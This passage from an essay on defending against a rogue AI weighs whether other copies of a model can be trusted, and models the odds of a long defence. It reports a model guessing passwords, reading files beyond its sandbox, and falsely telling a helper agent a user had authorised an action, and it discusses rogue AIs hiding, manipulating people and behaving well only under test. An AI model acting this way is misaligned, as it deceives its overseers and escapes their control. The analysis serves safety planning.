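Time may be the tightest constraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI has sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. At that rate, a year's progress takes a little over six months. AIs can also speed up the checking, but they can't give a model a year of ordinary use in six months. If a rogue comes from the newest generation, the defenders that people have had time to check will probably be older. This approach raises *a*, the highest level at which people can align a defender, but *a*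 may keep trailing the frontier.

### Does one rogue copy show that the others are misaligned?

A rogue at level 100 doesn't prove that people can't align AIs at level 100, though the argument so far depends on that inference. The company may be running 1,000 copies of the same model, of which one has gone rogue. If the others are trustworthy, the company already has 999 defenders exactly as capable as the rogue.

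Whether the other 999 copies can be trusted depends on what went wrong. In a shared failure, training gave every copy the same bad goal, and the others may only be waiting for an opportunity to act on it. In an isolated failure, one copy went wrong because it encountered something unusual, such as a misleading instruction or a malicious file, and the rest would still act as intended.

A single incident should make the company more worried that its other copies share the fault, especially if it had thought isolated failures were rare. Suppose it had thought there was a 1% chance of a shared fault, which would certainly produce a rogue copy this month. If isolated failures had a 10% chance of producing one, the incident raises the chance of a shared fault to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. If they had only a 1% chance, it rises to about 50%.

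Anthropic's *Risk Report* similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company thinks severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in its models. But it is less confident that it could prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment than from the context-dependent kind. If every copy of a model is misaligned, the copies used as monitors are too.

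Real failures can be hard to classify as shared between models or isolated to one. In the login test, all the released Claude models tried to guess passwords every time, so that habit is clearly shared. In another case, an outside tester had closed Fable 5.1 off from the rest of a computer, and the model used a flaw in the setup to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. It did this in only one of thousands of trials, which suggests an isolated failure, but the tester then found that Fable 5, the previous model, had used the same flaw.

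Copies of a model have identical parameters, so their behavior differs only because of their instructions, what they have seen and done, and chance. A failure that looks isolated may therefore be one that any copy would repeat in the same situation, and a rogue AI can try to recreate that situation. If a malicious file made the first copy go rogue, for example, the rogue can send the same file to the security AIs.

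Something like this happened on a very small scale inside Anthropic. Fable 5.1 asked a helper agent to post comments on a programmer's work, and the helper refused because the user hadn't given the order. Fable 5.1 then started another helper and falsely told it that the instruction came directly from the user. A separate safeguard blocked the command. The first helper's refusal shows that one agent's misbehaviour needn't spread to the agents it works with, but Fable 5.1 could try again with a new helper that didn't know about the refusal.

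The company can investigate by giving many copies the rogue's instructions and history and seeing how many also go rogue. If nearly all do, it shouldn't use that model as a defender against this rogue, at least until it has found the cause. If almost none do, the failure may have been a rare accident. But the copies could also share a bad goal and be behaving well because they recognise the test, and the models most capable of opposing the rogue are also the most likely to recognise it.

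The difficulty premise holds if failures are mostly shared across copies of a frontier model, but fails if they are mostly isolated, because ordinary copies of the same model can then serve as defenders. A mixed defence is safer when nobody knows which is true. The company could use copies of the frontier model to hunt for the rogue, while older models and people monitor those copies and control the passwords they need.

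### Must defenders keep pace for ever?

People who have lost trust in all their most capable AIs might switch them off. Players who included AI experts and current or former government officials tried this in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*. After an AI openly went rogue, they shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers.

The players lost anyway, according to one participant. It took them a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it. At the end they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

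This was a game, so it shows what informed people expected, not what would happen, but it does point to a mistake real governments could make. A shutdown helps if it reaches every copy of the rogue, but if it misses one, it may hurt the defenders more than it hurts the rogue. Vermeer's other last resorts have the same weakness. Cutting the internet would at best contain the rogue, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to help them coordinate. Destroying electronics from space could ruin the computers the defenders need to fight back.

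If people keep some capable AIs running as guards, they have to decide how long to keep improving them. The rogue may get better while it hides. Careless developers may also create new rogues, and since open-weight models lag the frontier by only months, more and more people will be able to run an AI that was recently the best in the world. If defenders always need to match the strongest possible rogue, careful developers can never stop at level 100. They would have to align an AI at level 110, then one at 120, and each time they might create the next rogue themselves.

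If the rogue builds a more capable successor, it too has to make sure the successor shares its goals, and it may not know how to do that any better than people do. A cautious rogue might therefore stay at level 100 for a long time. It would also struggle to train a successor on a few hidden computers, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one. Governments that keep control of the large data centres could slow it down without building a stronger AI. But the rogue might steal a newer model, find a way to train one with less computing power, or accept the risk that its successor will have other goals.

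How long a defence can last depends on whether the danger falls over time. If the chance of defeat stays at 10% a year, people have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. If they start at 10% and halve the danger every year, their chance of never losing is about 81%. They could reduce some of the danger by verifying software, installing air filters and tracking powerful computers, none of which becomes misaligned. The more they rely on such measures, the less often they need to replace their defending AIs with more capable ones, and the more time they have to check each new one before trusting it.
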